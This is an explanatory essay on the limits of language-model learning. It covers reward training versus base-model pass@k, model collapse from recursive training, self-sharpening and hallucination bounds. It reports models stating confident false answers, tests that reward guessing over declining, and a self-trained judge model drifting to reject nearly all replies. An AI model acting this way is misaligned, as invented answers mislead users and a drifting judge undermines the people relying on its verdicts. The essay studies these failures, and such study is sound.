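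It is harder to say how often such searches fail. OpenAI had published ten other mathematical results that summer. The company said that finding them cost roughly $2,000 in computing in total, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) read the figure as a cost per problem and noted that OpenAI had not mentioned how many problems the model tried without success. The solved problems show that the model can find new results, but nobody can calculate its success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

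### Does reward training add solutions?

Unlike FunSearch, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the language model's parameters, so that the model answers better without a search. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this training adds by comparing base models with reward-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves.

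The trained versions solved more problems with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On a set of mathematics and science problems called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points when each had 128 attempts per problem. The researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students. Both versions solved 19 of the problems, only the base model solved another 4, and neither solved the remaining 7. Yue and colleagues concluded that reward training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. Training on solutions from a stronger model did add some, and a model trained that way stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried.

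Reward training can make a model better on the first attempt but worse after many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 1 percent of the time. Reward training makes its answers less varied, so it then solves the first problem 95 percent of the time and the second only 0.01 percent of the time.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.5% | 96% |
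| Reward-trained model | 47.5% | 51% |

At large k, pass@k can also reward guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would solve a given problem within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read some of the base model's working. For 24 of 25 very hard problems that it had solved in an easier collection, at least one attempt had sound reasoning. This supports their conclusion for that collection, but is weaker evidence about AIME.

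Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning were right, and used another language model to judge the reasoning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, a reward-trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts. So part of the base models' advantage with many attempts came from right answers reached by wrong reasoning. This result depends on the judge, and language models often accept faulty mathematics, as the previous section showed.

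### Longer training and harder tasks

Another possibility was that the models had not been trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. On a collection of logic puzzles, its first-attempt success rate rose from about 4 to 59 percent. On some puzzles, including a planning task called boxnet that was not part of the training, the trained model often succeeded where the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts.

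The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, the trained model's advantage shrank or reversed as k increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reward-trained model, so it was not strictly a base model.

In *The Invisible Leash* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues re-examined the ProRL model with far more attempts per problem. Two of them, Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi, had also worked on *ProRL*. The team found that training made some new solutions reachable, but more often made previously reachable ones disappear. They also argued that such training remains tied to the starting model because it cannot reward a solution the model never produces.

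*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) intervened on a base model as it worked on hard competition problems, to find which parts of its answers had to change for it to match its reward-trained version. The paper attributes the trained model's gain to a few decisions that the base model would not make. This fits both sides of the dispute, because most of the trained model's working resembles the base model's, but the few differences determine whether it reaches the answer.

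*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the small steps a model can already do, which makes longer solutions possible. The arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem 35 percent of the time without having learned any new steps.

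### How many attempts count as already knowing?

The claim that a base model already contains a solution needs to specify k, the number of attempts allowed, because without a limit it is true of any solution that can be written down. A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so it could produce any text. A model that chose evenly among 201,088 tokens would produce a given 100-token proof about once in 10⁵³⁰ attempts. With unlimited attempts, even this untrained model would have a pass@k of 100 percent on every problem that has a written answer.

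A sensible limit depends on what somebody could afford to generate and check. Suppose an attempt costs one cent:

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for an even chance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | $7 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | $6,930 |
| 1 in a billion | 693 million | $6.9 million |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ | More than the world's yearly output |

In the first row, it is fair to say that the model already had the solution, and most of the evidence from Yue and colleagues falls in this range. In the last row, that claim is uninformative. The boundary between the two cases is blurry, and it moves as computing gets cheaper.

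Somebody who generates 693 answers also needs a verifier to recognise the right one. Reward training uses the verifier in advance, so that the first answer is more often right for a person who cannot check it. Raising a solution's probability from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 amounts to about 10 bits of selection, using the bit-counting in the previous section. That selection may be worth much more to a patient asking about a drug than to a mathematician with a proof checker.

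Counting whole attempts also underestimates what search can reach. If a result takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, complete attempts succeed about once in 10³⁰, so at any practical k the model would seem not to contain the result. If a verifier can check each step separately, the model needs about two tries per step, or 200 in all. FunSearch benefits from this when it keeps a program that is slightly better than the last and prompts the model to improve it. A base model's pass@k is therefore not an upper limit on what it can find with a verifier that detects partial progress.

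AlphaZero is the best evidence that reward training can do more than bring out what a network already contains. It reached superhuman play by training on the results of its own games. Its untrained network gave every legal move some probability, so in the loosest sense it already contained perfect chess. But with about 35 legal moves in a typical position, the chance of randomly choosing one particular sequence of 40 moves is about 1 in 10⁶².

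AlphaZero also had an advantage that most reward training lacks. It always played an opponent of its own strength, so both sides won some games at every level and it could always learn from the results. A fixed mathematics problem, however, does not become easier for a weak model, and a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason standard reward training stays within the base model's range. The problems that most require new reasoning provide no reward. The paper's remedy is a curriculum that gives the model outside help with problems it cannot yet solve until it earns some rewards.

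A better base model also makes training more likely to find a correct solution. Suppose training allows eight attempts per problem. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that any of the eight succeeds is 0.08 percent, so the model will almost never learn from that problem. If a larger model solves it once in 100 attempts, the chance is 7.7 percent, and training can start to reinforce the solution over repeated rounds.

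## What happens when models train on their own outputs

Reward training gives a model its own answers with a verdict on each. Without the verdicts or anything else from outside, the model is in a closed loop and can learn only from what it already produces. By the data processing inequality, a closed loop cannot add to a model's information about the world, and in practice each round usually loses some. After enough rounds, the outputs can turn into nonsense, which researchers call model collapse. Yet some models give better answers after closed-loop training, at least for a while.

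### A curve that narrows each round

In the simplest example, someone measures the heights of 100 people and fits a normal (bell) curve, whose two parameters are the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). They then draw 100 artificial heights from the curve, fit a new curve to those, and repeat the process without measuring anyone else.

The usual method of fitting, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It uses the sample's own average as the mean, and the average squared distance from it as the variance. But a sample lies closer to its own average than to the mean of the curve it came from. With two samples, for example, the fitted mean is exactly halfway between them, wherever the true mean is. If a curve with variance σ² produced n samples, their average misses the curve's mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average. The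 fitted variance leaves this part out, so its expected value is

σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (n − 1)/n

With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1 percent each round. After 100 rounds, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, remains.

The fitted mean also moves at random. After 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation away from the true mean. If many people repeated the procedure separately, each would get a narrow curve centered in a different place.

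Statisticians can correct the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the variance the same on average. However, *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the variance in any one run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. For example, if each round multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average stays the same, but one increase and one decrease together leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of the original variance. A few runs with a huge variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink.

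Larger samples slow the process in proportion. With 10,000 samples a round, 99 percent of the expected variance remains after 100 rounds.

### Why rare cases vanish first

Suppose a word appears once in a collection of text. A model learns the frequency of every word exactly and generates a new collection of the same size. The word has about an e⁻¹, or 37 percent, chance of being missing from the new collection. If it is missing, the next model, trained on this new collection, gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. The frequency of a common word also varies from round to round, but it starts much further from zero.

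Suresh and colleagues derive the chance that a word survives. If it appears λ times in the original text, the chance that it is still there after k rounds is approximately

1 − e^(−λ × g)

where g is 1 for the first round, and each further round replaces g with 1 − e^(−g). This gives the following chances of survival:

| Appearances in the original text | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
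|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Facts about obscure people and places can be lost in much the same way as rare words. Suresh and colleagues also trained simple models that predict each word from the few before it, and generated a million tokens per round. The number of distinct words fell about as fast as their formula predicts. They conclude that forgetting is slow in these simple cases if the samples are large. Real models can lose information faster because they have other sources of error besides sampling.

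### The experiment that made model collapse known

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They list two sources of error besides sampling. A model may be unable to represent its data, as when someone fits a single normal curve to data with two peaks, and training may fail to find the best parameters even when good ones exist. All three kinds of error can build up from one generation to the next.

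They tested this with OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters, which they first trained further on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next generation of the model.

The researchers measured performance on real articles by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits, so lower is better. Training on real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. When later generations of the model trained only on generated text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data at each generation, performance declined only slightly.

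Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some text it would almost never have produced. For example, given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about church architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition did not help, and later models did even worse.

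The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but two features of the experiment made collapse more likely. The software generated text by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step, so rare text was less likely to appear than under ordinary sampling. The main version also discarded the original articles after the first generation, whereas much of the old text on the web remains when new text is added.

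### Keeping the original data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much difference keeping the old data makes. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model generate a new collection of the same size. In one version of the experiment, the next model trained only on the new stories, while in the other it also trained on all the earlier ones.

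In models of every size, the loss rose with each generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The researchers also tried replacing the old stories with increasing amounts of generated text, to match the size of the accumulated collection. The loss still rose, though more slowly, so the benefit of accumulation came partly from keeping the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those stories, so they were "real" only in the sense that the small models had not generated them.

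Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. When the researchers replaced its data each time they retrained it, it eventually produced only one kind of face. When they let the data accumulate, the decline was much slower but did not stop. The faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Each generation adds new noise. If the new data replaces the old, the noise from every round counts in full and the expected squared error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulates, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the training set at that point. Its noise therefore changes the fit by only 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

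1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With the error of the first model set to 1, the results are:

| Generation | New data replaces old | Replacement with growing amounts of generated data | Old and new data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

In this example, keeping the old data limits the damage, but no later model is as accurate as the first. The language models whose loss fell had also trained for more steps, which may explain their improvement. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the standard remedy is to keep including real human data.

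### When a little generated text limits progress

Keeping the original data prevents the error from growing without limit, but generated data can still stop the error from falling. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues, called strong model collapse, in which adding more data can stop improving a model when as little as 0.1 percent of its training data is generated.

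A simple average shows how this can happen. Suppose real measurements vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 1, while generated ones centre on a value that is too high by 1. If 0.1 percent of the data is generated, the average will be too high by 0.001, however large the dataset. The average of a million real measurements has a random error of about the same size (1/√1,000,000 = 0.001), so collecting more data in the same proportions hardly helps beyond that point. The remaining error is very small in this example, so a small share of generated data need not do noticeable harm.

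Adding parameters does not reliably prevent the harm from training on generated data. According to *Context Collapse*, among models too small to fit their training data exactly, larger ones tend to suffer more from generated data because they learn its subtle flaws. However, *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds that generated data can improve learning by reducing bias.

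### Filtering and editing generated data

Developers can also check generated data and train only on what passes. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) worked out when such selection prevents collapse in simple classifiers, and tested it on news summaries written by Llama 2.

The verifier doesn't have to be very accurate if many of the examples are already right. If 60 percent are right, and the verifier accepts 80 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones, then 80 percent of the examples it accepts are right. Feng and colleagues identify conditions under which even a weak verifier lets the trained model surpass the one that generated the data. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* finds that an outside verifier, a person or a better model, can prevent collapse during repeated training.

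A filter can only select from the model's outputs, so it cannot restore a rare word that the model no longer produces. Blalock suggested in dblalock that developers could give rare items extra weight, but this works only while the model still generates some of them.

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) changed individual tokens in human-written text instead of having a model write whole passages. They proved that this keeps the error below a fixed limit, and in their experiments, training on the edited text improved the models' performance.

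### How a model can sharpen its own answers

A model can also rank its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues, whose idea of sharpening came up earlier, studied training in which a model generates several answers, scores them itself and learns to give the higher-scoring ones more often. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer.

Generating many answers and comparing them differs from setting the temperature near zero, which picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers begin with "Let" and then divide equally among three results, while the other 40 percent begin with "By" and all reach a fourth result. At a temperature near zero, the software picks "Let" and reaches a result with a probability of only 20 percent. A model that generates many answers and compares them will find the result with a probability of 40 percent.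 Training on such choices lets the model give that result without repeating the search.

The gains and limits are easy to see in a test of 100 questions, if sharpening makes the model always give the answer it ranks highest:

| Type of question | Number of questions | Chance of a right answer before | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ranks the right answer highest | 60 | 50% | 100% |
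| The model ranks a common mistake highest | 30 | 20% | 0% |
| The model almost never produces the right answer | 10 | 0.01% | 0% |
| All questions | 100 | 36% | 60% |

Accuracy rises from 36 to 60 percent without any new facts, and then stops rising. More rounds cannot help because the model now always gives the answer it originally gave most often. Sharpening would leave someone with a reliable verifier worse off. Before sharpening, a few dozen attempts at each of the 30 questions in the second row would almost certainly have found the right answer.

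*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports a similar split in a real model. Training on accumulated generated data tended to strengthen skills the model was already good at and weaken those it was bad at. An average score can hide this. Having a model revise its answers in writing also has limits. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, the improvement usually levels off within a few rounds, and a model that judges its own work badly can become more confident in its mistakes.

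Some models improve even when their outputs are not ranked. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, had base models write text without any prompt, then trained them on that text unchecked. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters got better at reasoning, mathematics and programming after training on about 5 million tokens of its own text. The same amount of ordinary public text did not produce these gains in mathematics and programming. The same procedure did not improve a Llama model at mathematics and made it worse at programming.

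The small Qwen model also learned more from its own text than from text by a larger, more capable, later-generation Qwen model. Alemohammad and colleagues infer that the training brings out abilities a model already has instead of adding new ones. This fits the difference between Qwen and Llama, but they did not identify the mechanism. Concentrating on the most probable outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the largest early gain in school mathematics came from text sampled at a temperature of 1.25, which makes improbable tokens more common. That gain faded as training continued.

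In a related experiment with Pythia, another family of models, this kind of training reduced word-for-word recall of training passages by more than 95 percent, while test scores stayed the same or improved. A model can therefore lose many stored details and still keep its general skills.

### The judge that rejected nearly everything

A model that ranks answers can itself change during training. In *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, Li, Sun and Deng describe a model that judged whether chatbot replies met users' requirements, such as being concise. In one version, the model had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to compare against. The researchers trained it repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts.

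The judge accepted fewer replies after every round, until it rejected nearly all of them, even though the researchers used the same replies throughout. Each criticism looked plausible, so the problem was hard to notice from the judge's explanations alone. Li, Sun and Deng mention this as ongoing work and give no figures.

They present the result as a prediction of the data processing inequality. The inequality implies that the judge could not learn more about the users' real requirements, but not that it would become stricter. A judge that drifted towards accepting everything would also have satisfied the inequality, so the direction of the drift must have come from the model or the training method.

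Li, Sun and Deng recommend keeping the judge fixed while the other model learns. They cite an Anthropic system in which one AI agent proposes solutions and a separate, unchanging agent evaluates them. But even a separate judge may share the mistakes of the model it evaluates. In Zenil and colleagues' tests with sequences of digits, models from the same family departed from the mixture of programs in more similar ways than models from different families did (an average correlation of 0.47 versus 0.29). They chose this comparison after seeing other results, so the evidence is only suggestive.

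### What the mathematics rules out

Zenil and colleagues argue more generally that a model does not improve merely by learning to match its own outputs. A model that predicts text has the lowest expected loss when its probabilities match those of the text's source. If the source is the model itself, they already match. A perfect learner with unlimited samples would therefore stay the same, while one with limited samples would drift, as the normal curve did. This argument does not cover sharpening, because ranking changes which outputs the model learns to imitate, but sharpening still adds no information about the world.

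The result changes if the model gets some correction from outside, such as data from the world. Suppose this data makes up a share α of each round's training data, the rest comes from the model, and the model learns the mixture perfectly. Each round then multiplies the difference between the model and the world by 1 − α. With a share of 1 percent, 37 percent of the difference remains after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500.

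Zenil and colleagues prove that the model then approaches the world as long as the share always stays above some fixed level. They argue that a share that shrinks towards zero leads to collapse. By the calculation above, however, even such a share can sometimes be enough. If it is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the remaining difference after three rounds is

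1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4

and it continues to fall towards zero. The share must not shrink too quickly, though. If it is 1/4, then 1/9, then 1/16 and so on, half of the original difference remains forever. These calculations ignore the errors that each round of training adds, which are part of the argument for collapse and would require more correction in practice. The correction does not have to be human text, either. Zenil and colleagues give proof checkers, performance tests and scientific measurements as examples of outside evidence that could support continued improvement.

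Some popular accounts left out these conditions. Web Directions' *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* criticises a blog post that presented an earlier version of the paper as proof that language models can never improve themselves. That version already stated that its results did not cover every form of self-improvement, and it excluded systems that keep receiving an outside signal. AlphaZero was such a system, because the rules of chess determined the result of each game.

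Web Directions overstates the opposite case when it calls the closed loop "a system nobody is building". Alemohammad and colleagues built one on purpose, and in another the judge model trained on its own verdicts. Developers could also approach one by accident if unlabelled, unchecked text from models gradually replaced human text in their training data.

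## Errors that no larger model can remove

If a person's birthday is not in a model's training data, neither adding parameters nor training the model on its own outputs can teach it that birthday. Larger models do correct many mistakes that smaller ones make, so missing information must be only one of several causes of error.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

| Why the model gets the answer wrong | Example | What could remove the error |
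|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the prompt or training data determines the answer | A birthday that nobody has published | New information |
| The answer is determined, but working it out takes too long | The two 1,024-bit prime factors of a published number | Far more computing, or a faster method |
| The answer is determined and easy to work out, but the model has not learned how | The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK | Better training or a better model |

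The data processing inequality puts only the birthday out of reach. It allows correct answers about a number's factors and a word's letters, because in the theorem's sense the number and the word already contain that information.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models had to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, answered 2 or 3. The letters are hard to count because the software divides such a word into tokens like D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

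Some errors of this kind persist at any model size but can be removed by changing the model's design. Kalai and colleagues describe a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both times it predicts from "out of" alone, so it gives "her mind" and "his mind" the same probabilities for both sentences and is wrong at least half the time on average. Giving the model the whole sentence as input would fix this, but adding parameters would not.

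### A ceiling set by the prompt

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to measure how much of a task is out of reach because of missing information. If X is the prompt and Y is the wanted answer, the task's reliability ceiling is

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

R* is the share of the uncertainty about the wanted answer that the prompt removes. The model produces its output from the prompt, so by the data processing inequality the output cannot carry more information about that answer than the prompt does. Majumdar concludes that no model of any size can have a reliability above R*.

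The shortfall has two parts. Some of it comes from context that somebody could supply, such as a document or a test result. Majumdar calls this context C_r. The rest comes from context with no fixed value, such as the taste of an unknown reader, which Majumdar calls C_u. If the prompt and both kinds of context together settle the answer, then

1 − R* = I(C_r; Y | X) / H(Y) + I(C_u; Y | X, C_r) / H(Y)

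For example, suppose a hotel has 16 rooms in eight neighbouring pairs, and a booking assistant has to predict which room a guest will choose. At first all 16 are equally likely, so H(Y) is 4 bits. The guest's message asks for a sea view, which half the pairs have. The hotel's booking list shows that only one of those pairs is free. The guest will pick one of its two rooms on a whim.

| What the assistant has | Rooms still possible | Bits supplied, out of 4 | R* | Best chance of naming the right room |
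|---|---|---|---|---|
| The message | 8 | 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| The message and the booking list | 2 | 3 | 75% | 50% |

The booking list removes half of the total uncertainty, and the guest's whim accounts for the last quarter. Majumdar proves that extra context never lowers the ceiling and can raise it by at most the part due to C_r. This is why giving a model relevant documents, worked examples or access to a database helps.

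Majumdar compares the best scores on public tests as evidence that ceilings differ. On most writing tests, the leading models scored similarly, well below full marks. On the mathematics tests where they scored similarly, the top scores were nearly perfect. This fits the theory, but models may also score similarly because they are trained on similar data.

### What the ceiling leaves out

The last column of the hotel table shows that R* differs from the probability of a right answer, and the gap can be large. If a disease affects 1 patient in 100 and the prompt contains nothing relevant, R* is 0, but a model that always answers "no" is right 99 percent of the time. So Majumdar's conclusion holds only if reliability means a share of bits, which is not what most users mean by it.

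Majumdar gives a separate formula for the chance of failure. For a single choice among n options, only one of which counts as right, it becomes

chance of failure ≥ (H(Y) − 1) / log₂ n − R*

The formula gives a correct minimum for the failure rate, but that minimum can be far too low. With the message alone, it is 3/4 − 1/4 = 50 percent, but the assistant will fail at least 87.5 percent of the time. With the booking list, it is 0, but the assistant will still fail half the time.

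The ceiling also depends on which answers count as different. If the guest would be equally happy with either of the two free rooms, the assistant only has to identify the right pair. That takes 3 bits, all of which the message and the list supply, so the ceiling rises to 1. Majumdar makes the same allowance for code, because many programs can pass the same tests. Ambiguity can therefore lower R* even when every user would be satisfied.

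A more serious problem is that the definition does not account for what a model learned in training, so R* can be the same for a model that can answer a question and one that cannot. Suppose the question is Ana's birthday, with 365 dates equally likely, or about 8.5 bits of uncertainty. Her name gives no information about the date, so R* is 0, even though a model that read her birthday in training can give it. One could instead say that Ana has only one birthday, so the question does determine the answer, but then R* is 1 even for a model that has never come across Ana.

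Adding the training data D to the definition solves this:

I(X, D; Y) / H(Y)

The data processing inequality still applies, because the model gets information about the world only from D and the prompt. This corrected ceiling is 1 if the training data contains Ana's birthday and 0 if the data contains no clue to it. A larger model can get closer to the ceiling because it can store more of its data, but it cannot exceed it. The ceiling therefore depends on the dataset as well as the task, and it can rise when developers collect more data.

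For mathematics, the ceiling R* is 1, because the question always determines the answer. It is also 1 for factoring a 2,048-bit number, and even for deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop running, which no program can do correctly in every case. A ceiling of 1 means only that no information is missing. Majumdar tells companies that fully specified tasks "can be automated directly", but this does not follow from a ceiling of 1.

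### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. These answers are hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. Their paper explains why base models hallucinate even if every sentence in the training data is true.

A base model imitates its training text. If that text nearly always puts a date after "was born on", the model will supply a date even for people it has never seen, and will be right about once in 365 times. Its error rate therefore depends on the share of questions about people whose birthdays are missing from the data, which the birdwatcher's rule described earlier can estimate. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in the data are about people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20 percent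 of similar questions will be about people whose birthday does not appear at all. The model will get nearly all of those questions wrong, even if it has memorised every birthday that appears once.

The exact result covers facts with no pattern behind them. For N training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose fact appears only once, and w is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which they forecast a 30 percent chance of rain. Base models tend to have a small δ, because otherwise a simple rescaling of their probabilities would reduce the loss.

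If s is 20 percent and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 7.7 percent with a million examples and 18.9 percent with a billion. With 10,000 examples the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some well-calibrated model has an error rate of about s, so with plenty of data this minimum is nearly exact.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" derives a minimum error rate for a model's statements from how well its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones. The paper uses a test with equal numbers of valid statements and random false ones, in which a statement passes if the model gives it a high enough probability. The model's error rate when producing statements is at least about twice the share of statements that this test misclassifies. When nothing distinguishes a person's real birthday from the other 364 dates, the test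 is wrong half the time, so nearly all the dates that the model gives must be wrong.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger model trained on the same data faces the same limit. The limit is harmless when s is close to zero, as it is for the capitals of countries, which appear in the data many times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, that models also invent references to books and articles, although real publications are usually mentioned in several places. In that case the information was available but the model failed to learn it, so a better model could make fewer of these errors.

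Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration is not enough to escape the limit. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data, and prove that in their setting a model that innovates will very probably produce falsehoods. More data does not prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements.

The conclusion that a model's new statements are nearly always false depends on two assumptions that Das and Srivastava make: true statements are rare, and, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. These assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for addition, where the rule separates right sums from wrong ones even if the data contained neither. The chemical formulas mentioned earlier fall between the two, because known materials give some guidance about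 unknown ones.

### Declining to answer

None of these limits forces a model to say something false, because it can say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers some questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but by their theorem it must be badly calibrated, which here only means that it doesn't write about birthdays the way people do.

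The data processing inequality does not prevent a model from answering "I don't know" either. If Ana's birthday was not in the training data, the model cannot work out the date. But the inequality does not rule out the model detecting that the date was missing, because that depends only on the data, and the model was trained on all of it.

A model does not have to be large to detect its limits. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline to answer, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

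Finished chatbots still guess, partly because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, and declining earns nothing. OpenAI compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
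| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right, as a share of questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, if each error costs a point | −4 | −51 |

By the usual measure o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

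p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, t is 0.75, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75 percent likely to be right.

The 2026 paper tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it declined. The published scores imply these results:

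| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three of the models and about one third in the fourth, without adding any facts or parameters. It also removed some correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

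The models declined more often when told about the penalty, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

A model that declines every question makes no errors, but it is useless. Declining also cannot prevent errors that the model has no way to detect. If a person's only obituary in the training data misprints a date, a model may repeat the wrong date with complete confidence.

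### Questions that no program can always answer

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable for every language model, however large. Its proofs rely on the theory of what computers can calculate and on the finite size of models.

One proof uses diagonalisation, as the proofs about the permanent do. It lists all the models in some class and all possible questions. It then defines the "true" answer to question 0 as something other than model 0's answer, does the same for question 1 and model 1, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. But these "true" answers are built from the models' answers and need not be the real answers to anything people ask. They are also computable, so a program outside the list could answer every question correctly.

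A second theorem extends this to infinitely many errors per model, but the printed proof has a mistake. For question k, the proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof still gives only one error per model. Contradicting the models in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on would fix this, because each model would be contradicted infinitely often, although the truth would still be artificial.

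The argument from undecidability starts with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that always answers "yes" or "no" to this question must be wrong infinitely often. If it made only finitely many mistakes, somebody could add a list of corrections and obtain the program that Turing proved impossible.

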